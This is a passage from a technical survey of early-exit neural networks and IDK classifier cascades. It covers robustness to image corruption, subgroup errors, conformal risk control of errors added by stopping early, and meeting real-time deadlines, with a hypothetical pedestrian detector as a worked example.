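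On the question-answering data with the confident mistakes at layer four, this method reached 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for the full model and 90.6 to 91.9 percent for other early-exit methods. Across six language tasks, it was 1.85 times as fast as the full model. The reward needs no correct labels, so the method can be adjusted during use. But if the reliability estimate is too high on unfamiliar inputs, the program receives high rewards for stopping on wrong answers and cannot detect the errors.

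*Know What You Don't Know* proposes a classifier at each layer to detect difficult inputs and send them to an expert, either a larger model or a person. Bajpai and Hanawal report half the risk of a wrong prediction and 2.05 times the speed of the full network. They measure this risk only on inputs that the network handles itself, and assume that the expert labels the rest correctly. A braking system with a 21 ms deadline could not wait for a person, and a larger model would also take time.

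### Bad weather, blur and sensor noise

Few studies have tested early exits under distribution shift, and most of those used small, artificially corrupted photographs. The broadest is *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, by Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022). They trained two image classifiers with six exits on clean photographs and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption, including simulated snow, frost and fog, four types of blur and three types of noise.

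In ResNet-56, one of the networks, corrupting the CIFAR-10 images cut the final layer's accuracy from 91.2 to 66.7 percent. An ideal rule that stopped at the first correct exit would have reached 80.1 percent on the corrupted images. Rules that a real system could use were only about 1 percentage point more accurate than the final layer. Stopping early therefore did not lower accuracy on average, but the gap between practical rules and the ideal one was about 5 points wider than on clean images.

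Mehra and colleagues divide avoidable errors into underthinking, which means stopping before the first correct exit, and overthinking, which they define as passing a correct exit and stopping at a wrong one. Both became more common on corrupted images, and raising the threshold reduced underthinking but increased overthinking. Both include images that the final layer also gets wrong, so neither is the same as an added error, and the study does not show how many corrupted images the full network would have classified correctly.

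The main cause was worse calibration at every exit. Training on artificially altered images improved calibration and reduced both kinds of error. Adjusting the network's internal statistics to the corrupted images raised accuracy by about 10 points but barely changed how often the network stopped at the wrong exit.

Studies disagree on whether corrupted images exit earlier or later. Khalilian and colleagues found that far fewer noisy images than clean ones left at the first exit. *SAFE-KD* (2026) also reports that corruption lowers confidence and sends images to deeper layers. This improves accuracy, because SAFE-KD's error on corrupted images was 30.2 percent at the first exit and 20.9 percent at the last.

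Bajpai and Hanawal observed the opposite in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, with a model that captions photographs. The table gives the captions' CIDEr score, which measures their agreement with captions written by people, and the speed relative to the full model. JEI-DNN is an earlier method that learns when to exit.

| | Slight noise | Strong noise | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 142.5 | 128.6 | 10% |
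| JEI-DNN | 128.9, 1.58 times as fast | 93.9, 1.74 times as fast | 27% |
| Bajpai and Hanawal's method | 139.7, 1.70 times as fast | 125.5, 1.81 times as fast | 10% |

With JEI-DNN, the model stopped earlier as image quality fell, and its captions deteriorated much faster than the full model's. Adjusting the threshold during use prevented most of this extra loss. An operator who monitored only running time would have seen an improvement in both cases. So a developer cannot assume that fog or a dirty lens will make an adaptive network stop later.

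Another approach is to prepare for particular kinds of distortion. *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images* (2021) proposes exit branches that specialise in blurred or noisy images, and tests them at five strengths of each. The developer has to anticipate which types of distortion will affect the camera's images.

### Results for particular classes and groups

Tests by class or subgroup are even rarer, and some favour early exits. *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (2023) found that the first exit had both the smallest fairness gap between groups of people and the lowest accuracy. Choosing the exit by confidence reduced the gap by 74.5 percent compared with always using the final layer, and lowered accuracy by less than 1.7 percent on average. *Toward Fairness Through Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2023) also starts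 from the observation that deeper layers can be accurate overall but biased against some groups. However, it adds a fairness penalty to the training of every exit, so it provides little evidence about exits trained only for accuracy.

Biased training data can make a network stop earliest on images it classifies less accurately than average. *OccamNets* (2022) tested networks on image sets with misleading patterns, such as a colour or background that usually accompanies a class. In one case, the network correctly classified only 31.3 percent of the images that left at the first exit, compared with 42.4 percent of all images.

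*AD-EE* (2025) compared the layers of models that answer questions about road scenes. The best layer differed between types of object, and for some types an intermediate layer was more accurate than the last. A single threshold can therefore suit vehicles but be wrong for another type of object. None of these studies measured how many errors stopping early adds on partly hidden pedestrians.

### What an average can hide

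Suppose a developer tests the hypothetical pedestrian detector on 10,000 frames, of which 100 show a partly hidden pedestrian. The full network misses 5 of these pedestrians. The adaptive network misses the same 5 and makes 10 added errors by missing 10 more. Each network makes 195 errors on the other 9,900 frames.

| | Full network | Adaptive network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 100 hidden pedestrians | 5 | 15 |
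| Errors on the other 9,900 frames | 195 | 195 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 97.9% |

Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, while the miss rate for hidden pedestrians rises from 5 to 15 percent. If stopping early also prevented 10 false alarms that overthinking causes on empty roads, both networks would have the same accuracy, 98.0 percent, despite the extra missed pedestrians.

All 10 added errors come from frames that left at the early exit, since every other frame gets the final layer's prediction. A higher threshold prevents one of these errors only if the exit's confidence on that frame is below the new value. If the exit predicted "nobody" with 0.97 confidence on all 10, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would prevent none of the errors, but it would slow the processing of many frames the exit had classified correctly.

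A small random test could easily miss the problem. Among 1,000 frames drawn from the same roads, about 10 would show a hidden pedestrian, and the developer could expect one added error, with a 37 percent chance of finding none. A test with 100 frames of hidden pedestrians would reveal about 10 added errors if the developer ran both networks on each frame and compared their answers.

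## Can the errors caused by early stopping be bounded statistically?

A developer can choose the exit threshold so that early stopping adds errors on no more than a stated share of inputs, on average. This method, called risk control, compares thresholds on held-out calibration data and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The guarantee covers only future inputs that resemble the calibration data. Even when the guarantee holds, the network can fail on a rare group, such as hidden pedestrians.

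### Measuring the harm from stopping early

In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec and colleagues measure how much worse the adaptive output is than the output of the full network. Let ℓ be a loss, a number that is larger for worse outputs. Write ŷ_λ for the output with exit threshold λ, ŷ_L for the final layer's output and y for the correct answer. The performance-gap risk is

R_gap(λ) = E[ ℓ(ŷ_λ, y) − ℓ(ŷ_L, y) ]

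where E stands for the average over all inputs the system may meet. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The difference is then 1 for an added error, −1 if the early exit is right where the final layer would have been wrong, and 0 otherwise. The risk is therefore the share of added errors minus the share of errors that stopping early prevents.

Subtracting the full network's errors from those of the early exit can hide added errors, because avoided false alarms offset missed pedestrians. A developer can set every negative difference to 0 so that only added errors count. Jazbec and colleagues consider this a drawback because the network then exits later and saves less computation. For a pedestrian detector, setting them to 0 is still the better choice, since an avoided false alarm doesn't make up for a missed person.

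The consistency risk needs no labels, because it uses the final layer's output in place of the correct answer:

R_con(λ) = E[ ℓ(ŷ_λ, ŷ_L) ]

With the same simple loss, the consistency risk is the share of inputs on which the adaptive and full networks disagree. A developer can estimate it from unlabelled camera recordings by running both networks on each frame. Every error added by early stopping is also a disagreement, so a limit on the consistency risk limits added errors too. This limit is stricter than necessary because the risk also counts frames on which only the early exit is right or the two networks give different wrong answers.

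Both risks can also use the Brier loss, which sums the squared errors in the predicted probabilities of all classes. In a two-class problem, a probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.32. The Brier loss is useful when low confidence triggers a fallback, because the probabilities then matter as well as the predicted class.

### How to choose the threshold

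The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold whose measured risk is below the limit ε. But a lucky calibration set can make a bad threshold look good, so risk control adds a correction:

λ̂ = min { λ : n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε }

Here n is the number of calibration inputs, R̂(λ) is the average loss on them and B is the largest possible loss. If no threshold qualifies, the network runs in full on every input.

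The rule comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). If the developer knew the loss on the next input as well as the losses on the n calibration inputs, they could choose the lowest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most ε. If all these inputs come from the same source in random order, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new input is also at most ε. Because the developer doesn't know the new loss, the rule uses the worst possible value, B, which gives an equal or higher threshold. The expected loss is still at most ε, provided that a higher threshold never increases the loss on any input.

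The result is a guarantee in expectation:

E[ R(λ̂) ] ≤ ε

This average runs over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A single unlucky set can still produce a threshold whose risk exceeds ε. A stronger guarantee holds with high probability:

P( R(λ̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.1, at least 90 percent of possible calibration sets lead to a threshold that keeps the risk within the limit ε. To get this guarantee, the developer replaces the measured risk with an upper confidence bound, then lowers the threshold from its highest value and stops before the bound exceeds ε. A carmaker that calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every car has good reason to prefer this guarantee, because one unlucky calibration set would affect the whole fleet.

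### How much computation the guarantees still save

Jazbec and colleagues tested four early-exit image classifiers on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of network depth skipped by stopping early, averaged over the four classifiers. The high-probability guarantee uses δ = 0.1.

| Guarantee and calibration images | Performance gap, 1% limit | Performance gap, 5% limit | Consistency, 1% limit | Consistency, 5% limit |
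|---|---|---|---|---|
| In expectation, 100 | 47% | 61% | 34% | 51% |
| In expectation, 1,000 | 50% | 64% | 39% | 52% |
| High probability, 100 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 38% |
| High probability, 1,000 | 38% | 60% | 31% | 50% |

The risk on test images, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the limit in every case. With 100 images and a 1 percent limit, the high-probability version saves no computation, because 100 images are too few to show that a risk is below 1 percent. The in-expectation version does save computation in this setting, but only because it accepts a threshold if early stopping adds no more errors than it prevents on those 100 images.

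Savings were smaller on photographs of city streets, where the network had to label every pixel. Jazbec and colleagues calibrated a network with four exits on 400 images and required the high-probability guarantee. With a 1 percent limit on the loss of labelling accuracy, the better versions stopped only 5 to 10 percent earlier. A 5 percent limit raised this to about 35 percent. When they applied the 1 percent limit to the Brier loss instead, the network never stopped early.

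These percentages refer to depth. The savings in time and energy may be smaller because, as Crupi and colleagues found, early layers can use more time and energy per layer than later ones.

### Calibrating on the hidden pedestrians

In the hypothetical test of the pedestrian detector, early stopping added 10 errors on 10,000 frames, all of them on the 100 frames with hidden pedestrians. If only added errors count, B is 1 and the rule gives

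(10 + 1) / 10,001 = 0.11 percent

The detector therefore passes a 1 percent limit. That limit allows up to 99 added errors, and the full network finds only 95 of the hidden pedestrians, so an adaptive detector that missed all 95 could still pass.

Suppose the developer instead calibrates on the 100 hazardous frames alone, with a limit of 5 percent. If k is the number of added errors, the rule requires (k + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05, so k can be at most 4. At its threshold of 0.9, the detector has 10 added errors, which gives 11/101, or 10.9 percent, so the rule rejects that threshold.

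The developer then has to try higher thresholds. If the exit gave all 10 wrong answers a confidence of 0.97, the threshold must exceed 0.97. If 40 percent of all frames still stop early at that threshold, down from 70 percent, the mean time rises from 12.2 ms to 22 − 14 × 0.4 = 16.4 ms, which is still less than the static detector's 20 ms.

A high-probability guarantee is stricter. With δ = 0.1 and an exact binomial bound, it allows at most one added error in the 100 hazardous frames. A detector with a true added-error rate of 5 percent would produce two or fewer in about 12 percent of samples, so observing two is not enough evidence, at the 10 percent level, that the true rate is below 5 percent.

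Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to enforce limits for several groups at once. The developer sets a limit for each group, calculates the threshold each limit requires, and uses the highest. All the limits then hold in expectation, provided that a higher threshold never increases any of the losses. The groups may overlap, so a night-time frame with a hidden pedestrian can count towards both the night-time limit and the hidden-pedestrian limit. Because every frame gets the same threshold, only the calibration frames need group labels, and the car doesn't have to recognise a hidden pedestrian before deciding whether to stop early.

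Calibrating by group prevents numerous easy frames from masking failures in a small group. But easy frames must then meet the threshold required for the most difficult group, and each group needs enough frames. Even if early stopping adds no errors, a 1 percent limit requires at least 99 frames from each group. The guarantee is still an average within each group, so the limit could hold for hidden pedestrians overall while the detector does much worse on hidden children.

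### Why more depth has to help on average

The rule relies on a higher threshold being safer. In a network with several early exits, overthinking breaks this assumption for individual inputs.

Jazbec and colleagues therefore make a weaker assumption, that the average loss does not increase from one exit to the next:

E[ ℓ(ŷₗ, y) ] ≥ E[ ℓ(ŷₗ₊₁, y) ] for every exit l before the last

If later exits were worse on average, raising the threshold would use more computation and tend to produce worse predictions. A developer who found too many errors would then have no safe way to adjust the threshold, and would do better to remove the harmful layers. In the ImageNet networks, however, accuracy generally improved from one exit to the next.

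However, improvement on average is not enough to prove the guarantee in expectation, partly because changing the threshold affects only some inputs. For example, raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 affects only inputs on which an exit's confidence lies between these values. If later layers make the predictions on those inputs worse, the risk rises even though later exits are better overall.

The rule can also fail by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a counterexample in which the risk exceeds the limit even though the average loss never rises with the threshold. Suppose a developer compares 100 thresholds that each add errors on 10 percent of inputs, independently of one another, while running the full network adds none. With 100 calibration inputs and a 5 percent limit, the rule accepts any threshold with four or fewer errors. Each threshold has a 2.4 percent chance of passing, but the chance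 that at least one of the 100 passes is 91 percent. The expected risk is then 0.91 × 10 = 9.1 percent, nearly twice the limit.

A network with 100 early exits could behave like this and still satisfy the assumption in *Fast yet Safe*, so that assumption alone does not imply the paper's guarantee in expectation. In practice, neighbouring thresholds send most inputs to the same exits and produce mostly the same errors. Chance therefore has much less effect, which may explain why the measured risks stayed within the limits.

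Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculated how far the risk can exceed the limit. For m candidate thresholds and losses between 0 and B, the excess is at most

D = B √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + B / ( 2 √( 2n ln(2m) ) )

With 100 thresholds and B = 1, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration inputs, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.6 for 100,000. With 10,000 inputs, a 1 percent limit therefore guarantees only that the true value is at most 2.8 percent. A developer who needs a true 1 percent can subtract D from the limit before choosing the threshold, but D must then be below 1 percentage point, which takes more than about 32,000 inputs. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess shrinks this slowly in the worst case as n grows.

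There are several ways to avoid this penalty:

- **Use a single early exit and count only added errors.** As the threshold rises, the loss on a frame can then only stay the same or fall from 1 to 0. The original proof applies, so the calculations for the pedestrian detector are valid.
- **Use the worst loss at any higher threshold.** For a network with more exits, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each input's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or above. This restores the guarantee, but it saves little computation if many inputs suffer from overthinking.
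- **Require the high-probability guarantee.** The search starts at the highest threshold and works down, so it can end at an unsafe threshold only by first accepting the highest unsafe one. The probability of that is at most δ, whether or not performance improves steadily with depth.

A related method, Learn then Test, treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test and also doesn't require the risk to fall steadily with the threshold. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses it because the risk did not do so for many of the models and datasets in the study. Jazbec and colleagues found that their upper confidence bound saved more computation than Learn then Test, partly because it let the errors that early stopping prevented offset the ones it added. A developer who counts only added errors loses that part of the advantage.

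### Comparing with the truth instead of the full network

Limiting the errors that early stopping adds does not make the full network more accurate. Jazbec and colleagues saw this when they retrained their street-scene network on images from a computer game. The full network performed much worse than on real photographs, and its later exits were hardly better than the early ones. Stopping early therefore lost almost no accuracy, and even a 1 percent limit on lost accuracy allowed large savings. In the pedestrian example, the 5 people whom the full network misses do not count as errors added by the adaptive detector.

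*SAFE-KD* compares early predictions with the correct labels and, for each exit, limits the share of wrong answers among the inputs that leave there. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, because it counts an error even if the full network would have made it too. But it is still an average, so if 7,000 of the 10,000 frames leave early, missing 15 hidden pedestrians adds only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate at that exit.

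The share of wrong answers at an exit can also rise with the threshold. Suppose 100 frames leave at an exit and 2 are answered wrongly. If a higher threshold holds back 50 of the correct answers but neither of the wrong ones, the error rate at that exit rises from 2 to 4 percent. *SAFE-KD* cites conformal risk control for its guarantee, but Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original rule "can fail arbitrarily badly" for losses that behave this way.

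Angelopoulos proves a replacement for a single confidence threshold. The limit on the error rate grows from α to

α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1)

A developer finds K by ranking the calibration inputs by confidence, removing one at a time and counting how many places the chosen threshold moves. K is the largest of these moves. If its average, E[K], is 10 places with 10,000 inputs and α is 5 percent, the correction is only 0.2 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when wrong answers usually have lower confidence than right ones. If they don't, the threshold can move many places and the guarantee becomes weak. The developer also has to estimate E[K] from data, which introduces some error.

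#### Choosing where to compute

*Adaptive Computation with Conformal Certification* (Zaman, Ragnekar and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to parts of an image. A network first processes the whole image at low resolution and gives each region a score. A second network then processes only the high-scoring regions at full resolution. The loss is the share of the true signal, such as a tumour, in the skipped regions.

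Lowering the score a region needs for the second pass can only add regions to that pass, so the loss on an image cannot rise. The original proof therefore applies without any assumption about depth, and the loss is measured against correct labels. On scans of head and neck cancer, the method used 68 times fewer operations than the full-resolution network, and its overlap score with experts' tumour outlines was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for that network. Across all tasks, it ran 2.5 to 72 times as fast.

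Zaman and colleagues state three limitations of their guarantee. First, it covers the signal in regions left out but not errors in the second pass. In a test on simulated images of galaxies, the average error per pixel was nearly three times that of the full-resolution network, even though the method was working at its calibrated setting. Second, the guarantee limits only the average loss across images. If the average loss is limited to 10 percent, up to a fifth of scans could still lose more than half of their signal, and small tumours that are faint at low resolution are the most likely to disappear. Third, future scans must resemble the calibration scans, and scans from another hospital or machine may not.

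The same approach might suit a camera for detecting small, distant pedestrians, but Zaman and colleagues did not test it on driving. A 10 percent limit would be far too loose for that purpose, because the detector could miss the only pedestrian in one frame in ten.

#### Prediction sets that only shrink

Another approach is to have each exit output a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. Ordinary methods calculate the set separately at each exit, so the second exit can include an answer that the first ruled out. This is dangerous if, for example, a self-driving car has already acted as if there were no pedestrian.

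*Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the prediction sets can only shrink from one exit to the next. In the basic version, each exit calculates two probabilities for every possible answer. One is an average over many plausible values of the exit's weights, and the other uses a single random draw of those weights. The method divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the ratios from all exits so far. Once an answer's product exceeds 1/α, the method permanently removes that answer from the set.

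In an ideal version, the correct answer stays in the set at every exit with a probability of at least 1 − α. But that version draws the weights as if the network had already learned from the new input and its correct answer, which nobody knows in advance. The practical version uses only the training data. Its chance of losing the correct answer is at most

α + √( 1 − e^(−S) )

where S measures how much learning from the new example would change the distribution of the weights, added up over the exits. Even S = 0.01 raises the bound from 5 to 15 percent. The method therefore compares with the truth and covers all exits at once, but its guarantee is only approximate.

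On inputs unlike the training data, the set often shrinks until it is empty, and a car could use an empty set as a signal to start a fallback. But the set may first become very small, which looks like high confidence. If the network stopped then, it would never reach the exit where the set becomes empty.

#### A bound from the distribution of exits

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, bound the total error of an adaptive network on new inputs. They use PAC-Bayesian theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on a sample. For a network with fixed thresholds, the bound is

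error on new inputs ≤ measured error + √( (H + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n) )

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the entropy of the exits, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of inputs that leave at exit k. It is zero if all inputs leave at the same exit and largest if they are spread evenly across the exits.

For the pedestrian detector, with 70 percent of frames leaving early, H is 0.61. With 10,000 frames and δ = 0.1, the bound adds 2.0 percentage points to the measured error of 2.1 percent. The bound covers all errors, including those the full network would make. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler standard result, adds only 1.1 points if the frames were not used for training or for choosing the threshold. Even if the developer used them to choose among 100 thresholds, it would add only 1.9 points.

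Guo and colleagues found that the bounds were 1.5 to 3.9 times the observed differences across image and language tasks. They recommend the bounds mainly for choosing thresholds when labelled data are scarce, and say that the bounds are too loose to replace validation in high-stakes applications. As with ordinary risk control, the guarantee applies to the average over all inputs and assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the sample.

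### When future inputs differ from the calibration data

Risk control assumes that the distribution of the data stays the same between calibration and use. A threshold calibrated on dry summer roads, for example, comes with no guarantee in snow. Bajpai and Hanawal say risk control has the advantage of needing no assumptions about the distribution, but this is true only of the distribution's shape.

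If the developer knows how the mix of inputs will change, weights can correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each input x a weight w(x), which is its probability in use divided by its probability in the calibration data. For a new input x, the rule then takes the lowest threshold at which

( Σ w(xᵢ) Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) B ) / ( Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x) ) ≤ ε

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration input i.

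In the pedestrian detector's calibration data, 1 percent of frames show a hidden pedestrian. Suppose the car moves to a city where 3 percent do. Each of these frames then gets a weight of 3, and every other frame gets a weight of 0.98. The 10 added errors count as 30, and the rule gives at most (30 + 3)/10,003 = 0.33 percent, so the detector still meets the 1 percent limit. If 10 percent of frames showed a hidden pedestrian, the weight would be 10, and the rule would reject the threshold because the result for a new frame of this kind would be 1.1 percent.

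Aldirawi and colleagues extend weighting to losses that can rise with the threshold. Both versions correct for a change in the mix of inputs only if the correct answer for each input stays the same. Developers rarely know the exact weights, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration images from unlabelled images collected in the new conditions. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues does not cover errors in that estimate.

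A cruder bound covers changes that the developer can't describe with weights. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. If all the calibration inputs come from one source, the expected loss on inputs from another source can exceed the limit by at most B times this distance. If hidden pedestrians increase from 1 to 3 percent and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.02, so a 1 percent limit becomes 3 percent. The bound is of little use for a change such as the first snowfall, when nearly every image looks different and the distance is close to 1.

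Weights can't help in that case either, because they only change how much each existing calibration frame counts. If none of those frames shows snow, the developer has to collect frames that do and calibrate again.

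## Can a network with variable running time guarantee its deadline?

A network with variable running time can guarantee a deadline if its slowest path always finishes in time, even if few inputs take it. Early exits and cascades usually make the slowest path longer, because an attempt to finish early takes time even when it fails. These methods therefore need spare time before the deadline.

*Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines* (Baruah, Burns and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A fast classifier takes 5 units of time and answers on 60 percent of inputs. On the rest it outputs "I don't know" (IDK), and a fallback classifier, which always answers, takes another 10 units. This cascade averages 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 units, compared with a constant 10 for the fallback alone, but it takes 15 units on 40 percent of inputs.

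The cascade meets any deadline of 15 units or more and is faster on average. If the deadline is 12 units, the fallback classifier has to run alone and the saving is lost. A first classifier could run before it only if it took at most 2 units.

A classifier that fits within the deadline may still not reduce the average running time. *Optimal Synthesis of IDK-Cascades* (Baruah, Burns and Wu, 2021) shows that a single fast classifier lowers the average only if its time is less than its success probability multiplied by the fallback classifier's time. If the fallback takes 10 units, a classifier that takes 2 units must therefore answer on more than 20 percent of inputs. The same break-even rule applies to a single early exit, but here the classifier must also fit within the deadline.

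### Which classifiers to run, and in what order

Suppose that classifier k takes time Cₖ and answers with probability Pₖ. In this theory, a classifier succeeds if it gives any answer other than IDK, whether or not the answer is right. The average time of a cascade of n classifiers is then

E[T] = C₁ + (1 − P₁) C₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) C₃ + …

and the longest time is simply C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ.

The probabilities multiply in this way only if the classifiers are independent, which means that an IDK from one does not change the probability that another will answer. This may be roughly true of a camera and a radar. The best order for independent classifiers is by increasing C/P. This follows from comparing two neighbours A and B. Running A first takes C_A + (1 − P_A) C_B on average, and running B first takes C_B + (1 − P_B) C_A. The first sum is smaller exactly when C_A/P_A is less than C_B/P_B.

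The fallback classifier's ratio equals its running time, since its success probability is 1. Adding a classifier with a larger ratio increases the average running time. In the example, a classifier that takes 3 units and answers 20 percent of the time has a ratio of 15, so the designer should leave it out. One that takes 6 units and answers 75 percent of the time has a ratio of 8 and should run before the 5-unit classifier, whose ratio is 8.3. With both, the cascade averages 8.25 units, 0.75 less than the original cascade, but can take up to 21 units, 6 more than the original.

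Classifiers that process the same photograph are rarely independent, because the same photographs tend to be difficult for all of them. In the extreme case, which Baruah and colleagues call full dependence, the weaker classifier answers only on inputs where the stronger one also answers. If the weaker one answers on 60 percent of all inputs and the stronger one on 80 percent, the stronger one answers on only half of the inputs that the weaker one leaves unanswered, since (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

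Ignoring dependence between classifiers can lead to choosing the wrong cascade. In one example, the first classifier takes 5 units of time and answers 50 percent of inputs, the second takes 9 units and answers 80 percent, and a fallback takes 15 units. If the first two were independent, using all three in sequence would be best and would average 11 units. If they are fully dependent, that cascade averages 12.5 units, and leaving out the 5-unit classifier reduces the average to 12 units and the longest time from 29 units to 24.

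For fully dependent classifiers, numbered from weakest to strongest, the algorithm finds the best cascade step by step. Write f(i) for the lowest average time of a cascade that ends with classifier i. Then

f(i) = min { f(h) + (1 − Pₕ) Cᵢ } over all h < i

where h is the classifier that runs just before i. Setting h = 0 means that nothing runs before it, and f(0) and P₀ are both zero.

Real classifiers usually lie between the two extremes. In *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences*, Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran four ResNet image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers, on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They set each confidence threshold so that at least 95 percent of the classifier's answers were right. All four classifiers output IDK on 31.8 percent of the photographs. If they had been independent, with the same individual success rates, the figure would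 have been 5.4 percent. A designer who assumed independence would therefore expect the fallback classifier to run only about a sixth as often as it really would.

### Fitting a cascade to a deadline

To meet a hard deadline, Baruah and colleagues work backwards from the fallback classifier. Number the independent classifiers in order of C/P, with the fallback classifier as number n. Write E(k, d) for the lowest possible average time when classifiers k to n are available and d units remain. If only the fallback classifier is left, E(n, d) is Cₙ when d is at least Cₙ, and infinite otherwise. For every other classifier,

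E(k, d) = min { E(k + 1, d), Cₖ + (1 − Pₖ) × E(k + 1, d − Cₖ) }

The first term corresponds to leaving classifier k out, and the second to running it, which leaves less time for the others. An infinite value marks a choice that could miss the deadline, so the algorithm never selects it. In the opening example with a deadline of 12, running the fast classifier would leave 7 units for a fallback classifier that needs 10, so the second term is infinite and the algorithm runs only the fallback classifier.

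The table shows the best cascades for another set of classifiers. Three fast classifiers take 1, 2 and 3 units and answer on 40, 50 and 90 percent of inputs, respectively. The fallback classifier takes 10 units.

| Deadline | Classifiers before the fallback classifier | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1-unit | 7 | 11 |
| 13 | 3-unit | 4 | 13 |
| 14 | 1-unit, then 3-unit | 3.4 | 14 |
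| 16 | 1-unit, 3-unit, then 2-unit | 3.22 | 16 |

The first 3 units of spare time reduce the average by 60 percent, and the next 3 reduce it by only 8 more percentage points. A designer who can free a few milliseconds elsewhere in the system may therefore get most of the possible saving.

The algorithm runs before deployment, and its running time is proportional to the number of classifiers times the deadline. A similar algorithm handles fully dependent classifiers. If the dependences are arbitrary, a designer can measure the success probability of every combination of classifiers and search for the best order, which is practical for about a dozen classifiers.

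### What happens when the estimates are wrong

The longest time depends only on the running times, while the average time also depends on the success probabilities. *Optimal Synthesis of IDK-Cascades* concludes that a wrong success probability only reduces performance, but a wrong worst-case execution time (WCET) is a safety issue when the deadline is a safety requirement.

Suppose the fast classifier in the opening example answers on 30 percent of inputs instead of 60. The average time rises to 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 12 units, so the cascade is slower on average than the fallback classifier alone. But the longest time is still 15 units, so the cascade still meets a 15-unit deadline. If instead the fallback classifier can take 12 units rather than the 10 the designer allowed, the longest time is 17 units and the cascade can miss the deadline.

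This distinction concerns only time. The theory assumes that a confident answer is correct, and the confident mistakes described earlier break that assumption.

Even if a cascade meets its deadline, a poor average running time can drain a battery or delay other work. In *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades* (Baruah, Burns and Davis, 2023), the designer therefore sets a factor Γ in addition to the deadline. Whatever the true probabilities turn out to be, the cascade's average running time must be at most Γ times that of the best cascade that could have been built with knowledge of them.

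The test used data from the four ResNets, running times from a Jetson TX2 computer, a hypothetical fallback classifier that takes 250 ms, and a deadline of 450 ms. According to the measured probabilities, the best cascade runs ResNet-18, then ResNet-50, then the fallback classifier. It averages 142 ms and takes at most 322 ms. But if the probabilities were wrong, its average could be more than eight times the best possible. Setting Γ to 5 adds ResNet-34 to the cascade, which raises the average to 144 ms and the maximum to 360 ms.

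Protection against a slow average thus takes up more of the time before the deadline. If the deadline were 350 ms, no cascade of these classifiers would satisfy Γ = 5. With a 300 ms deadline, only one ResNet would fit before the fallback classifier, and ResNet-50 would be the best choice. The average running time would be 151 ms, but the longest would be 299.5 ms, just 0.5 ms under the deadline.

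### When one answer is not enough

A safety-critical system may need at least two classifiers to agree before it accepts an answer. In *Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification*, Baruah, Bate and colleagues (2024) require F + 1 classifiers to agree to tolerate F faulty ones. Two classifiers cannot confirm each other's answers if they share a sensor or often fail on the same inputs. If the answers differ, or too few classifiers answer, the system uses the fallback classifier's answer. To meet a deadline, their synthesis algorithm rejects any set of classifiers whose worst-case execution times, together with the fallback classifier's, add up to more than the deadline.

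The researchers used microphone, ground-vibration and camera recordings of three ground vehicles, and timed the classifiers on a Raspberry Pi 4. The hypothetical fallback classifier took 10,000 ms. Running one vibration classifier and one sound classifier before it reduced the average time to 8,515 ms and added only 19 ms to the longest time. Adding two more classifiers, one of which used the camera, reduced the average to 7,340 ms but raised the longest time to 11,652 ms.

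Requiring classifiers to agree removes much of the saving. With nine classifiers and a 40-second fallback classifier, the average running time was 0.5 seconds when one answer was enough, 23.9 seconds when the system had to tolerate one fault, and 39.4 seconds when it had to tolerate two.

Choosing the next classifier during inference can recover some of this time. Baruah and Burns, in *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, construct a case with four classifiers in which either the first two or the last two answer on almost every input. Running them in a fixed order takes 74 time units on average. Running the first classifier and using its result to decide which pair to rely on lowers the average to 50. The adaptive version also works with a shorter deadline, because the fallback classifier starts after at most 51 units instead of 99. On the vehicle recordings,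 however, it reduced the average by only about 1.1 percent.

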